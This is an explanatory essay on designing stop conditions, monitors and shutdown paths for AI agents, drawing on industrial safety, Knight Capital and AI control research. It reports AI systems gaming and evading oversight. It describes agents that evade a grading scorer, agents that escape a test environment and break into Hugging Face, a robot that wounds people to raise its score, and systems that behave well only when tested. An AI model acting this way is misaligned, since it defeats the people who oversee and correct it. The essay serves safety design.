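# Designing AI systems that can be paused, audited, isolated, corrected and shut down

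## What stop conditions are and how engineers stop other machines

A stop condition is a stated circumstance in which an AI system must cease or suspend operation, together with the means to make it do so. A rule that an assistant must halt when it starts sending confidential files outside the firm has no effect without a way to stop the assistant. An off-switch is also of little use until people have decided when to use it. The press and politicians mostly use the term "kill switch". A USA Today explainer from September 2026 applies it to any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by AI agents, from cutting the power to one building to shutting down the internet, which makes the term too broad to be much use for design.

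The subject has become more pressing with the spread of agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps with limited supervision. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It identifies the ability to act, with direct effects on other systems, as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Its ten principles for managing the resulting risks include interruptibility, auditability and human oversight.

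### Five ways to intervene

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks each one against the purchase order and sends payment instructions to the company's bank. One day a clerk notices that a supplier has received the same payment twice, and that two other payments went to an account nobody recognises.

The quickest response is a pause, which halts the system but keeps its state so that work can resume. The agent takes up no new invoices, but it keeps its queue and its notes on half-finished cases, so it could later carry on from where it stopped. Isolation means cutting the agent off from tools, accounts, networks or other systems while it may still be running. If the bank withdraws the agent's access, the agent can go on reading invoices and drafting payments, but it can't move any money. A paused agent that still has bank access could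 start paying again if someone resumes it by mistake, and an agent that has lost only its bank access may still be making wrong entries in the company's ledger.

An audit is an examination of a system's records, behaviour and safeguards by someone entitled to judge them. Here an accountant would go through the payment log to find out why the duplicate check let the second payment through. An audit does not itself stop the agent, and the accountant can carry one out while the agent runs. Correction means changing the system so that the fault does not recur and, where possible, repairing what it has done. The company would fix the duplicate check and ask the supplier to return the second payment. The repair may include a rollback, which returns the system, or the data it changed, to an earlier recorded state. The company can roll back its ledger to Monday night but not the transfers, because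 the money is now in someone else's account.

Shutdown ends the agent's operation, and the agent stays off unless a person decides to restart it.

The clerk can make two kinds of mistake. Letting the agent keep running after the double payment would be a missed stop, the failure to stop a system that ought to stop. But if the "duplicate" was really two genuine orders for the same amount, halting the agent was a false stop that delays payment to every other supplier.

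### Where a stop takes hold

An AI agent has several parts, and a stop can work on one of them without affecting the rest. One part is the harness, the ordinary software that runs a model as an agent and carries out the actions it requests. When an invoice for 4,200 euros arrives, for example, the harness sends the model the invoice's text and a list of available tools. The model returns text requesting a payment of 4,200 euros to a named supplier. The harness attaches a credential (a password, key or token that lets it use an account or service) and sends the instruction to the bank. It then passes the bank's reply to the model, and the cycle begins again.

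So the model only produces requests. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how law and engineering halt dangerous activity, concludes that even output in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until the harness executes it. The harness is conventional software, and revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection will stop it whatever the model produces. In a deployed product, several programs share the harness's work, including the one that drives the model and the connectors to outside services, so engineers have more places to intervene but may also overlook some of them.

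Cutting off the model may achieve little by comparison, because the harness can call on another company's model if the first becomes unavailable. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, likened the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script when he spoke to USA Today. He said a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that can sit anywhere on the internet, and concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. His concern is reasonable for a harness that someone has copied to machines nobody can find and that needs no particular account to do harm. The invoice agent is much easier to stop, because every copy of its harness needs the company's bank credential to move the company's money, and the bank can cancel that credential for all of them at once.

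### The questions every stop must answer

Perez objects to the kill-switch vocabulary because it makes stopping look like a single mechanical act. He treats it as a legal and institutional practice, and breaks it down into four questions, to each of which he gives a technical name:

1. What can be stopped ("technical affordances")? The answer includes the point at which the stop takes hold, its speed and the damage it may itself cause. The company can stop new payments in seconds, but not a transfer that has already cleared.
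2. Who may stop it ("interruption authority")? Stopping authority is the recognised right of a person, body or automatic mechanism to impose a stop. The clerk may have the button on her screen and no permission to press it.
3. On what evidence ("epistemic triggers")? A trigger is the evidence or event that calls for a stop, such as two identical payments within a day.
4. Whose knowledge counts ("epistemic standing")? The clerk may be right about the duplicates while company procedure recognises only the finance director's reading of the log.

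The fifth question is what state the system ends up in after it halts. A safe state is one in which the halted system does no further harm, and reaching it may require an orderly wind-down. The sixth is when the system may resume operation, and who must first prove that the fault is gone. Engineers in older industries have had to answer all six questions, often after accidents.

### Stopping a machine: power and failure

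The standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machinery, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power:

- Category 0 removes power at once from the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine. The stop is uncontrolled.
- Category 1 keeps the power on long enough to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on.

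According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, part of the documentation for one of its robot arms, a category 0 stop can take the arm off its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path and loses power once it stands still. The manufacturer uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when the safety-related part of the control system develops a fault. After such a fault, nobody can rely on the controller to steer the arm to rest, so category 0 is the better choice even though the arm may leave its path.

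Under the standard, an emergency stop must normally be category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Resetting the button must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it.

The invoice agent has rough equivalents of these stop categories. Killing the harness mid-step resembles category 0. If this happens after the bank accepts a payment but before the ledger records it, the books will still show the invoice as unpaid, and the next run will pay it again. A category 1 stop would let the harness finish or cancel the current payment, record the result and then give up its access. Pausing the agent while leaving all its credentials active is closest to category 2.

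Designers also have to decide what happens when the stop mechanism itself breaks. They usually choose a fail-safe design, in which loss of power or signal leads to the safe state. Perez describes this as dominant practice in process plants, though the relevant standard does not require it. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes a similar principle in the enabling device that a worker holds while teaching a robot its movements. The robot moves only while the worker keeps the device in its middle position. Either letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened worker might do either.

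A software counterpart would be a bank credential that expires every fifteen minutes unless a supervising program renews it. If the supervisor crashes, the credential expires and payments stop without anyone sending a command.

The rule does not always work, because losing power can itself be dangerous. OSHA warns that a burst hydraulic line can lose pressure and let a robot's arm drop on a worker. Stopping an AI agent can also be dangerous. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls energy allocation has diverted power away from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, capacity takes days to return, and the population has no other water in the meantime. The designer has to work out which state is safe before choosing the state a system enters when it fails.

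### Stopping a process and a network

Simply cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent, because a refinery or reactor holds material that is under pressure, at high temperature or in mid-reaction. Perez calls the remedy a sequenced shutdown. Designers fix the order of the steps in advance and back it with layers of protection. The operator responds to an alarm first. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment are the final layers.

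All of this depends on a person or a device recognising the danger. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, the control-room alarms sounded, but staff attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensate. A release of methyl mercaptan killed four workers.

The sequencing problem also arises with software agents, as Perez points out, because a halted system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent. A sensible order for the invoice agent would be to refuse new invoices, cancel the payments the bank has accepted for Friday, record whatever has already gone out, and only then revoke the credential. If the company revokes the credential first, the harness can no longer cancel anything, and somebody has to call the bank.

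Railways have a different difficulty because signals admit one train at a time to each stretch of track, so a stopped train changes what the trains behind and around it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the rear guard of a stalled train had to go back down the line at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner. On the way he laid detonators, small charges that exploded under the wheels of the next train. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal, which applied fail-safe design to communication. Today a crew can instead clip a wire across the two rails, which makes the signalling system register the section as occupied and turns the protecting signals to danger without anyone having to make a decision.

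The passenger alarm shows how a stop can work as designed and still go wrong. On current British trains, it applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. Nobody had told them that the alarm had got through, and about thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. A clerk overseeing an invoice agent also needs to be told that a stop request has got through. So do the people who run systems that depend on the agent's output, such as a stock-ordering agent that keeps buying as if the bills will be paid.

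A stopped train is not necessarily secure, either. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes. When a fire broke out in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. That left no engine running to feed the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and forty-seven people died. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure an unattended train.

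Aviation offers the best model for restarting a machine after a stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. When the agency lifted the order in November 2020, it required every aircraft to have specified corrections before flying again. Perez finds no equivalent sequence in AI governance.

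### Where the comparison breaks down

AI designers can borrow much from older industries, including safe defaults, a planned order of shutdown, confirmation that a stop command has arrived, and proof of safety before a restart. But unlike a train or a reactor, which is one object in one place, an agent can run as many copies. If a company starts forty instances of its invoice agent at the end of the month and one makes a bad payment, halting that instance leaves thirty-nine running, quite possibly with the same fault. Stopping them all requires an up-to-date list of which instances are running and which credentials each one holds.

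Control of AI agents is also more scattered. The Metropolitan Railway could put guards, drivers and signalmen under one rule book. With agents, according to Perez, the developer, the company that deploys the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. Bengio and colleagues likewise spread responsibility over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. How much this matters depends on what the agent can reach. If its only dangerous power is to move money from one bank account, the bank can end the danger alone, but if it holds credentials for a dozen services in several countries, someone has to coordinate all of them to block it.

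The last difference, which has no precedent in machinery, is that a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to stop it and act around it, whereas a train resists stopping only through its momentum. Researchers use the word corrigibility for a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resistance or manipulation. People have deliberately interfered with safety equipment before. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. People had written that malware, but with an AI agent the interference may come from the system that the operator is trying to stop.

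Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, so it must depend on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. Industrial robots already have a similar control called a "limiting device", which OSHA defines as one that stops all robot motion at the edge of a permitted space and is independent of the robot's control program. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent would be a daily payment limit that the bank enforces on its own computers, where neither the model nor the harness can change it.

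## Why a system should be designed so that it can be stopped

An expiring credential, a payment limit at the bank and an up-to-date list of running instances all cost money to build. On an ordinary day the invoice agent would pay suppliers just as well without them, so the company needs a reason to build them before anything goes wrong. Two possible reasons are accountability and expected losses.

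### Continuation and accountability

The argument from accountability runs like this:

1. People can hold a system to account only if someone can examine its conduct and then, depending on the findings, change it or end it.
2. A system without stop conditions continues whatever the examination finds.
3. So when the findings call for the system to stop, it carries on regardless.
4. A design that settles every such conflict in favour of carrying on ranks continuation above accountability, whether or not anyone chose that ranking.
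5. The design of a system without stop conditions therefore ranks continuation above accountability.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have stated parts of it, but none seems to have set out all five steps. *The Continuance Brief* (Sfougaras, 2025), a short manifesto that the artist drafted with ChatGPT, proposes independent audits at least twice a year and a pause in deployment for any system that does not comply. The blogger sarahusk writes in *anthropic is calling for a pause* that accountability in day-to-day operation depends on whether a system can keep going without a named person making the decision. *Operations & Failure*, a set of design notes for an AI assistant, comes closest to stating the conclusion. It says that conventional systems treat availability as a primary measure of success, whereas this assistant must become inactive whenever nobody can supervise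 it. These texts mostly assert their points rather than argue for them, so the reasoning has to be judged on its own merits.

A company may need to be able to stop its AI agent even though people usually hold the company, rather than the software, to account. A court can order the company to compensate a supplier while the agent that makes its payments keeps running. But if the company can't stop the agent, each judgment only adds to the company's bills, and the supplier's complaint has no effect on the next payment.

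The claim that such a system continues "whatever the examination finds" is also too broad. Engineers can repair some systems while they run, and the company might correct the duplicate check without halting payments. That works only when someone knows what is wrong and the harm done before the repair is tolerable. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, no repair was ready yet. So the argument applies to findings that call for an immediate halt, or that nobody yet knows how to address without one.

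### Omissions, pacemakers and dummy buttons

An omission can still be a ranking, even if the designer never thought about stopping and the design has no preferences of its own. "Ranks" here describes a pattern of outcomes, whatever anyone intended. If a hospital's rota leaves no doctor on duty on Sunday nights, the staff's rest comes before the needs of that night's patients, even if the manager forgot about Sundays.

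This reply means that a designer can't be blamed merely for having made a ranking in that sense. To criticise him, one has to show that he should have foreseen the conflict. The designer of a spelling checker can reasonably leave out a stop condition, since it's hard to imagine a finding about a spelling checker that would need urgent action. But anyone who builds an agent that moves money can easily foresee the conflict.

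Moreover, many systems keep running because people designed them to. *Operations & Failure* points out that engineers go to considerable lengths to keep conventional systems running through disruptions. Suppose someone has set up a supervising program to restart the invoice agent's harness every time it exits. If the clerk kills the process, the agent will be paying invoices again a minute later.

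Pacemakers and flight controls must not simply stop, but a stop condition can require a handover instead of a power cut, so that something simpler takes over the essential function. *The “big red button” is too late* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes such a handover for robots. A minimal control program first synchronises with the robot's sensors and motors. When it is ready, the software layer beneath the AI freezes the AI, and the minimal program brings the robot to a state in which someone can safely switch it off. Arnold and Scheutz compare this to passing control between an autopilot and a human pilot.

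Similarly, if a pacemaker's adaptive software malfunctioned, the device could fall back on a fixed rhythm that keeps the patient's heart beating while the software is stopped. Where engineers can't build an adequate fallback, though, the objection holds, and keeping the system running should take priority.

A stop button can also give false reassurance. The product designer Joe Macleod, in *Kill Switches. Killed*, calls the kill switch a "psychological crutch" because it reassures people that they could end a system no matter how powerful it became. A finance director who trusts the clerk's button might give the agent a higher payment limit. If the button only closes a window on the clerk's screen, the company is worse off than it would be without the button.

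That is a good reason to distrust untested buttons, but it does not weaken the argument, because a button counts as a stop condition only if it stops the system. Macleod himself wants designers to treat endings as "design imperatives" and to build reversibility into the core of a system. Sfougaras suggests adding a visible shutdown path to one high-impact system and testing it under load with an external reviewer. But even a passed test can be misleading. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers designed cars to recognize an emissions test from how the tester used the accelerator, and to pollute less during the test.

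### Pulling the plug

Another objection is that every system already has an off-switch, because someone can always cut the power. Alan Turing mentioned the idea in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951. If machines came to think more intelligently than people, he said, we might still keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". His point was that even with this power we should feel greatly humbled as a species; he was not proposing a safety measure. The essay *Mocking AI Panic* reads the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. Turing was less confident of human control in the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he wrote that at some stage we should have to expect the machines to take control.

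Two other passages in these lectures matter more for design. In the radio talk, Turing pointed out that we can give a machine its orders without knowing what they will lead to, just as we can plant a seed without understanding germination. If so, someone has to examine what a machine does in order to judge it, because reading its instructions is not enough. In *A Heretical Theory*, he imagined a schoolmaster who teaches a machine while a mechanic keeps it in running order. If the mechanic suspects that it has been operating incorrectly, he may put it back to an earlier position, which engineers would now call a rollback, and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there.

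In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that being able to unplug a machine is not enough, because people may act too late. He rejected the popular assumption that people can interfere with a machine at any time because they made it. By the time a driver has seen the danger and reacted, he wrote, the car may already have hit the wall. Speed alone can cause this problem, even in a machine that does not surpass human intelligence, because people may not understand what a fast machine was doing until long after it has finished.

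An operator needs information as well as enough time to act. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Likewise with a machine, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This can happen even when the machine is not especially fast. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could switch it off on any day, but he goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

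Wiener wrote that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire. He did not conclude that engineers should build better switches, but few designers can be that sure of the purpose, which is a reason to build machines that people can interrupt in time.

Cutting the power works only if one supply feeds the whole activity, which may not be the case for an agent running as forty instances. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In most of the agent incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was the technical capacity to stop the system rather than the legal authority. This suggests that cutting the power is not always an option, though the classification rests on two models' judgement of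 incident reports.

After these replies, the argument still shows that anyone who designs a system capable of serious harm must state and defend the circumstances in which it will carry on against the findings of the people who examine it. The designer of a pacemaker can do so in a few sentences, but the designer of an invoice agent would find it much harder, because most suppliers can wait a day for their money. The argument doesn't show that every system needs an off-switch, or that a designer who left one out cares more about profit than safety.

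### What the ability to stop is worth

A company that pauses a working agent can restart it the next morning, but it may never recover money that a faulty agent has sent to a stranger. Owners therefore have an economic reason to keep the ability to stop a system, at least until they have seen how it behaves.

Suppose a system earns 10 a month for 12 months, in thousands of euros. There is a 5% chance that it has a fault from the start, and such a fault costs 100 a month for as long as the system runs. Without a stop, the company earns 120 and faces a 5% chance of losing 1,200, so the expected value is:

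120 − 0.05 × 1,200 = 60

Now suppose the company can stop the system, and that if there is a fault it has a probability *d* of finding it after one month. When it finds the fault, it has earned 10 and lost 100, so it ends the year at −90 instead of −1,080. The stop has saved 990. Since a fault has only a 5% chance of existing, the expected gain is 0.05 × 990 × *d*, and the expected value becomes:

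60 + 49.5*d*

If the company is certain to find the fault, the system is worth 109.5, nearly twice as much as before. If it has no chance of finding it, *d* is zero and the stop is worth nothing, however well the engineers built it. Wiener's ataxic patient has the same problem, because his muscles work but he has no information to guide them. If the company's monitoring would find half of such faults, the stop and the monitoring together are worth 24.75, so the company should spend no more than that on them.

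Each further month the company takes to find the fault reduces the gain from stopping the system by 4.5*d*. If the company took six months, stopping it would add only 27*d*.

The example overstates the benefit of stopping because it leaves out false alarms. Suppose that after the first month the company has a probability *f* of permanently shutting down a healthy system by mistake. It would lose the remaining 110 of earnings, at an expected cost of 104.5*f*, so a false-alarm rate a little under half the detection rate would cancel the benefit. If the company only paused the healthy system for a month while it checked, the expected cost would fall to 9.5*f*. A cheap, reversible pause is therefore worth using on much weaker evidence than a permanent shutdown.

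The example also assumes that damage builds up steadily. If the fault did all its damage in the first month, stopping the system at the end of that month would prevent none of it.

### Knight Capital and the difficulty of adding a stop later

According to an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an automated router at the American trading firm Knight Capital was processing 212 small orders from retail customers on 1 August 2012. In 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders into the market and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A news report, *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), puts the loss at more than $460 million, which works out at about $10 million a minute.

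A stop condition failed in Knight Capital's order router. The router received "parent" orders from Knight's trading platform and sent "child" orders into the market to carry them out. Feldman's legal case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, explains that a feature in the router's old code counted cumulative quantities and stopped the server from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight moved that feature and never retested the code. Later, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. Some customer orders then triggered the defect. According to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*, the router could not detect when it had filled an order, so nothing stopped it from sending more.

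The case shows why it is hard to add or move a stop in a finished system. A stop needs the right information at the place where it acts, and Knight's count was useful only to the code that sent out child orders. Programmers who rearrange a working system can separate a stop from that information without noticing, because a stop makes no visible difference until someone needs it. They will find the fault only if they test the stop after each change. They also have to install the change on every machine, since a single server without it can cause the damage.

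The company with the invoice agent would face similar work. If it designs the agent from the start to send every payment through one gateway, a halt at the gateway stops them all. If it adds a halt two years later, its programmers must first find every route by which a payment can leave, including any one-off script written to clear a backlog. By then, other departments may rely on uninterrupted payments and may resist the change.

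Knight's router, however, originally had a stop and lost it through later work, so the case is stronger evidence for retesting stops than for the claim that late additions fail. Some late additions succeed, but railways had been running for decades before a statute made US interstate railroads fit continuous brakes. As Perez notes, Congress required the brakes in 1893 so that the engineer could control a train's speed.

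When operators can't stop only the part of a system's use that needs stopping, they may have to stop much more of it. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Knight had also received dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began, according to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors*, but it ignored them, and no mechanism halted the system in response. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards and had not properly reviewed how well its controls worked. Knight settled for $12 million in the regulator's first enforcement action under its market access rule.

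*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, says other brokers should have controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. If Knight's losses built up evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

### Whether a red button comes too late

Even an automatic halt has to wait until something aberrant happens. Arnold and Scheutz regard this as the main weakness of what they call the "big red button". They grant, for the sake of argument, that proposals to keep a learning system from resisting interruption work, but object that these proposals leave open when to press the button. If operators wait for bad behaviour, some of the damage will already have happened. By then the system may also have learned other harmful habits, and after a restart it could return to the same point.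 To act earlier, operators need a way to foresee the behaviour, which a button doesn't provide.

One example is a self-driving car that keeps learning from experience. The car slows down when it recognises pedestrians waiting at an intersection. Over time it "unlearns" how to recognise them, because it reaches its destinations sooner when it doesn't slow down. Its owner may notice only that journeys are shorter, until the car fails to slow down for someone stepping into the road.

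As an alternative, Arnold and Scheutz propose an "ethical core", a testing program that sits beneath the AI. The AI runs in a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and has no access to anything outside it. The core treats the AI as a black box and works as follows:

1. At intervals, which may be random, the core matches a simulation to the system's current surroundings.
2. It copies the AI and starts the copy inside the simulation, while the original carries on with its work.
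3. It puts the copy into an ethically difficult situation to which the core already has an acceptable answer.
4. If the copy responds well, the core shuts the copy down and leaves the original running. If the copy fails, the core stops both, after a minimal control program has prepared to take over from the original.

In the paper's example, a rescue robot is told to report the locations of as many wounded people as possible. It finds that it can raise its score by wounding healthy people and reporting them. With an ethical core, a simulated copy of the robot would probably do this to simulated people before the real robot hurt anyone, and the core would shut the real robot down. For the invoice agent, the simulation would need little more than a fake inbox and a fake bank. The copy would receive the same invoice twice, and if it paid both times, the company would learn of the fault before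 any supplier did.

The proposal is a sketch, and the paper acknowledges that passing the test does not guarantee good conduct and that the scenarios have to resemble what the system will meet in reality. It says that systems with explicit ethical rules, whose behaviour people could verify in advance, would be preferable, but that most developers are unlikely to build them.

Arnold and Scheutz's design depends heavily on secrecy, because an AI that recognises the test can behave well only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. They argue that generating a moral problem together with its solution is computationally easy, while solving one is hard for any system, however intelligent. They do not prove this, and even if it is true, a system might still notice that its surroundings are simulated. Perez reports that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents tried to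 evade the automated scorer that graded them in a test of their hacking abilities. That was a different kind of test, but it suggests that designers cannot count on capable agents to leave the testing apparatus alone.

The ethical core and the stop condition are largely compatible. The core has its own stop condition, which triggers unusually early, and it carries out the stop from a layer that the AI cannot reach. How much the early trigger adds depends on whether the damage builds up over time or happens all at once. For the system with a 5% chance of a fault, finding the fault before the first month instead of after it would raise the gain only from 49.5*d* to 54*d*. For a fault that does all its damage at once, only the early trigger would help.

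The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Arnold and Scheutz accept a red button as "just one form of back-up" and want engineers to put more of their effort into finding faults beforehand. Their design does not require an external button, but leaving one out would be a mistake, because the core can test only for the kinds of situation its scenario generator covers. If a supplier calls to say her money has gone to a stranger's account, the clerk needs to be able to halt the agent, even if its copy passed a test that morning.

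## What should trigger a stop

The supplier's phone call is a trigger, but it comes after her money has gone. The company can stop the agent sooner if the agent reaches a fixed limit, runs unsupervised or behaves unusually, or if a test shows that its model has a dangerous ability.

### Fixed limits and lost supervision

A fixed limit needs the least judgement. The harness or the bank counts minutes, steps or euros, or checks each recipient against an approved list, and refuses any action that falls outside the limit. Suppose the company limits each instance of the invoice agent to 20,000 euros in payments a day, 50 steps per invoice and suppliers in its ledger. The step limit will stop an instance stuck in a loop, and the ledger check will block payment of an invoice from an invented firm.

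Such limits measure activity rather than harm, so a fraudster who gets the agent to change an existing supplier's account number can take 19,000 euros without crossing any of them. Forty instances can together pay out 800,000 euros a day, so the company also needs a limit on the total. The limits will also cause false stops, especially at the end of the month, when honest invoices pile up. If staff raise the limit after each false stop, it will eventually be too high to stop anything.

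A limit works best where the agent has no legitimate reason to cross it. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Because the connection itself triggers the stop, nobody has to decide first whether the model was doing any harm.

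An agent should stop when it no longer receives a signal that it is being supervised. The bank credential that expires unless a supervising program renews it works this way, and the same rule can cover people, so that the agent starts no invoices if no clerk has logged in by nine. If the grace period is short, brief network faults will stop healthy agents, but a longer one gives faulty agents more time to run unsupervised. A worse failure occurs when the monitor keeps sending its signal but no longer receives any data, perhaps because someone moved the payment log and the monitor is reading an empty file. The company can guard against that by adding a fake duplicate payment to the log every hour and pausing the agent if the monitor fails to flag it.

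### Odd behaviour, reports and test results

An anomaly trigger compares what an agent does with what it normally does. If the invoice agent starts reading payroll files at three in the morning, something may be wrong even though it has not exceeded any limit. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's layered checks for such signs. Probes first search for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person, who decides what to do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

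OpenAI tested the system by replaying records from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a real incident in September, a model in training reached the internet through misconfigured DNS, the internet's address directory. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September incident is better evidence, because OpenAI ran the replay already knowing what had happened in July. Neither case shows how often the same monitors would flag harmless work.

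Anomaly detection misses faults that were there from the start. If the agent has overpaid one supplier since its first day, the detector will treat the overpayments as normal.

People can notice harm that no designer thought to measure, but they may not act on it. Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People can also press the button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure riders. The company could let a call from any supplier complaining about its agent pause payments to that supplier, but require a second sign, such as a discrepancy in the log, before halting the agent entirely.

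A measured capability can justify a stop before the system has done anything wrong. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August, based on tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model then in development. Perez reports that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard of evidence, which makes sense when failing to stop would do great harm. Such tests can miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out, and can also prompt a halt over an ability that nobody would have misused.

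### Why most alarms are false

When danger is rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor catches 99% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- Real alarms: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- False alarms: 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

So there are about 5,100 alarms, and only about 2% of them are real. The monitor is still useful, because a flagged task is almost 200 times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random. But 2% is weak evidence, and whether it justifies a stop depends on what the stop costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping a dangerous task would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless one. Stopping is worthwhile when:

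*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

With *p* at 2%, a stop is justified if the potential harm is more than about 50 times the cost of a false stop. If a pause takes 10 euros' worth of a reviewer's time, it is justified for any task that could do more than about 500 euros of damage. If a shutdown costs 1,000 euros in lost and repeated work, the threshold is about 50,000 euros.

Suppose each dangerous task would do 20,000 euros of damage. Shutting down every flagged task would waste about 5 million euros on false alarms to prevent just under 2 million euros of damage, so the company would be better off with no monitor. Pausing every flagged task would cost only about 51,000 euros. If the reviewers then recognised 19 in 20 of the real alarms, about five dangerous tasks would get through and do 100,000 euros of damage. Pausing is therefore far better, and the reviewers can still shut a task down when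 they find stronger evidence.

A second automatic check could supply some of that evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first monitor and its errors were independent, it would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 25 of the false ones. About 80% of the alarms raised by both would be real, which may be enough for a shutdown. But both monitors may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless tasks, in which case the second adds little evidence.

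The case for pausing first weakens as the harm grows. If each dangerous task did 1 million euros of damage, the five that the reviewers let through would cost about 5 million, as much as all the false shutdowns together. Above that level, the company should shut the agent down at the first alarm. It should also do so below that level if a pause would leave the danger in place, for example because an attacker is using the paused agent's credentials.

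The monitor also raises no alarm for one of the 100 dangerous tasks, so no response to alarms can help with it. If even one miss would be unacceptable, the company should either set a fixed limit that makes the harm impossible or not give the agent such tasks.

### Drift

A monitor that judges each action separately can miss a danger that no single action reveals. Suppose the invoice agent reads a supplier's bank details, copies them into a working file and emails the file to an outside bookkeeper who asked for a summary. Each step is ordinary, but together they leak the details. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, call this safety drift and try to predict it.

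After every step, Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor updates three scores: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these scores into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Reading sensitive data and then irreversibly sending something over the network counts as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori used recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from each level to the others. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. The monitor uses it to look up the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold.

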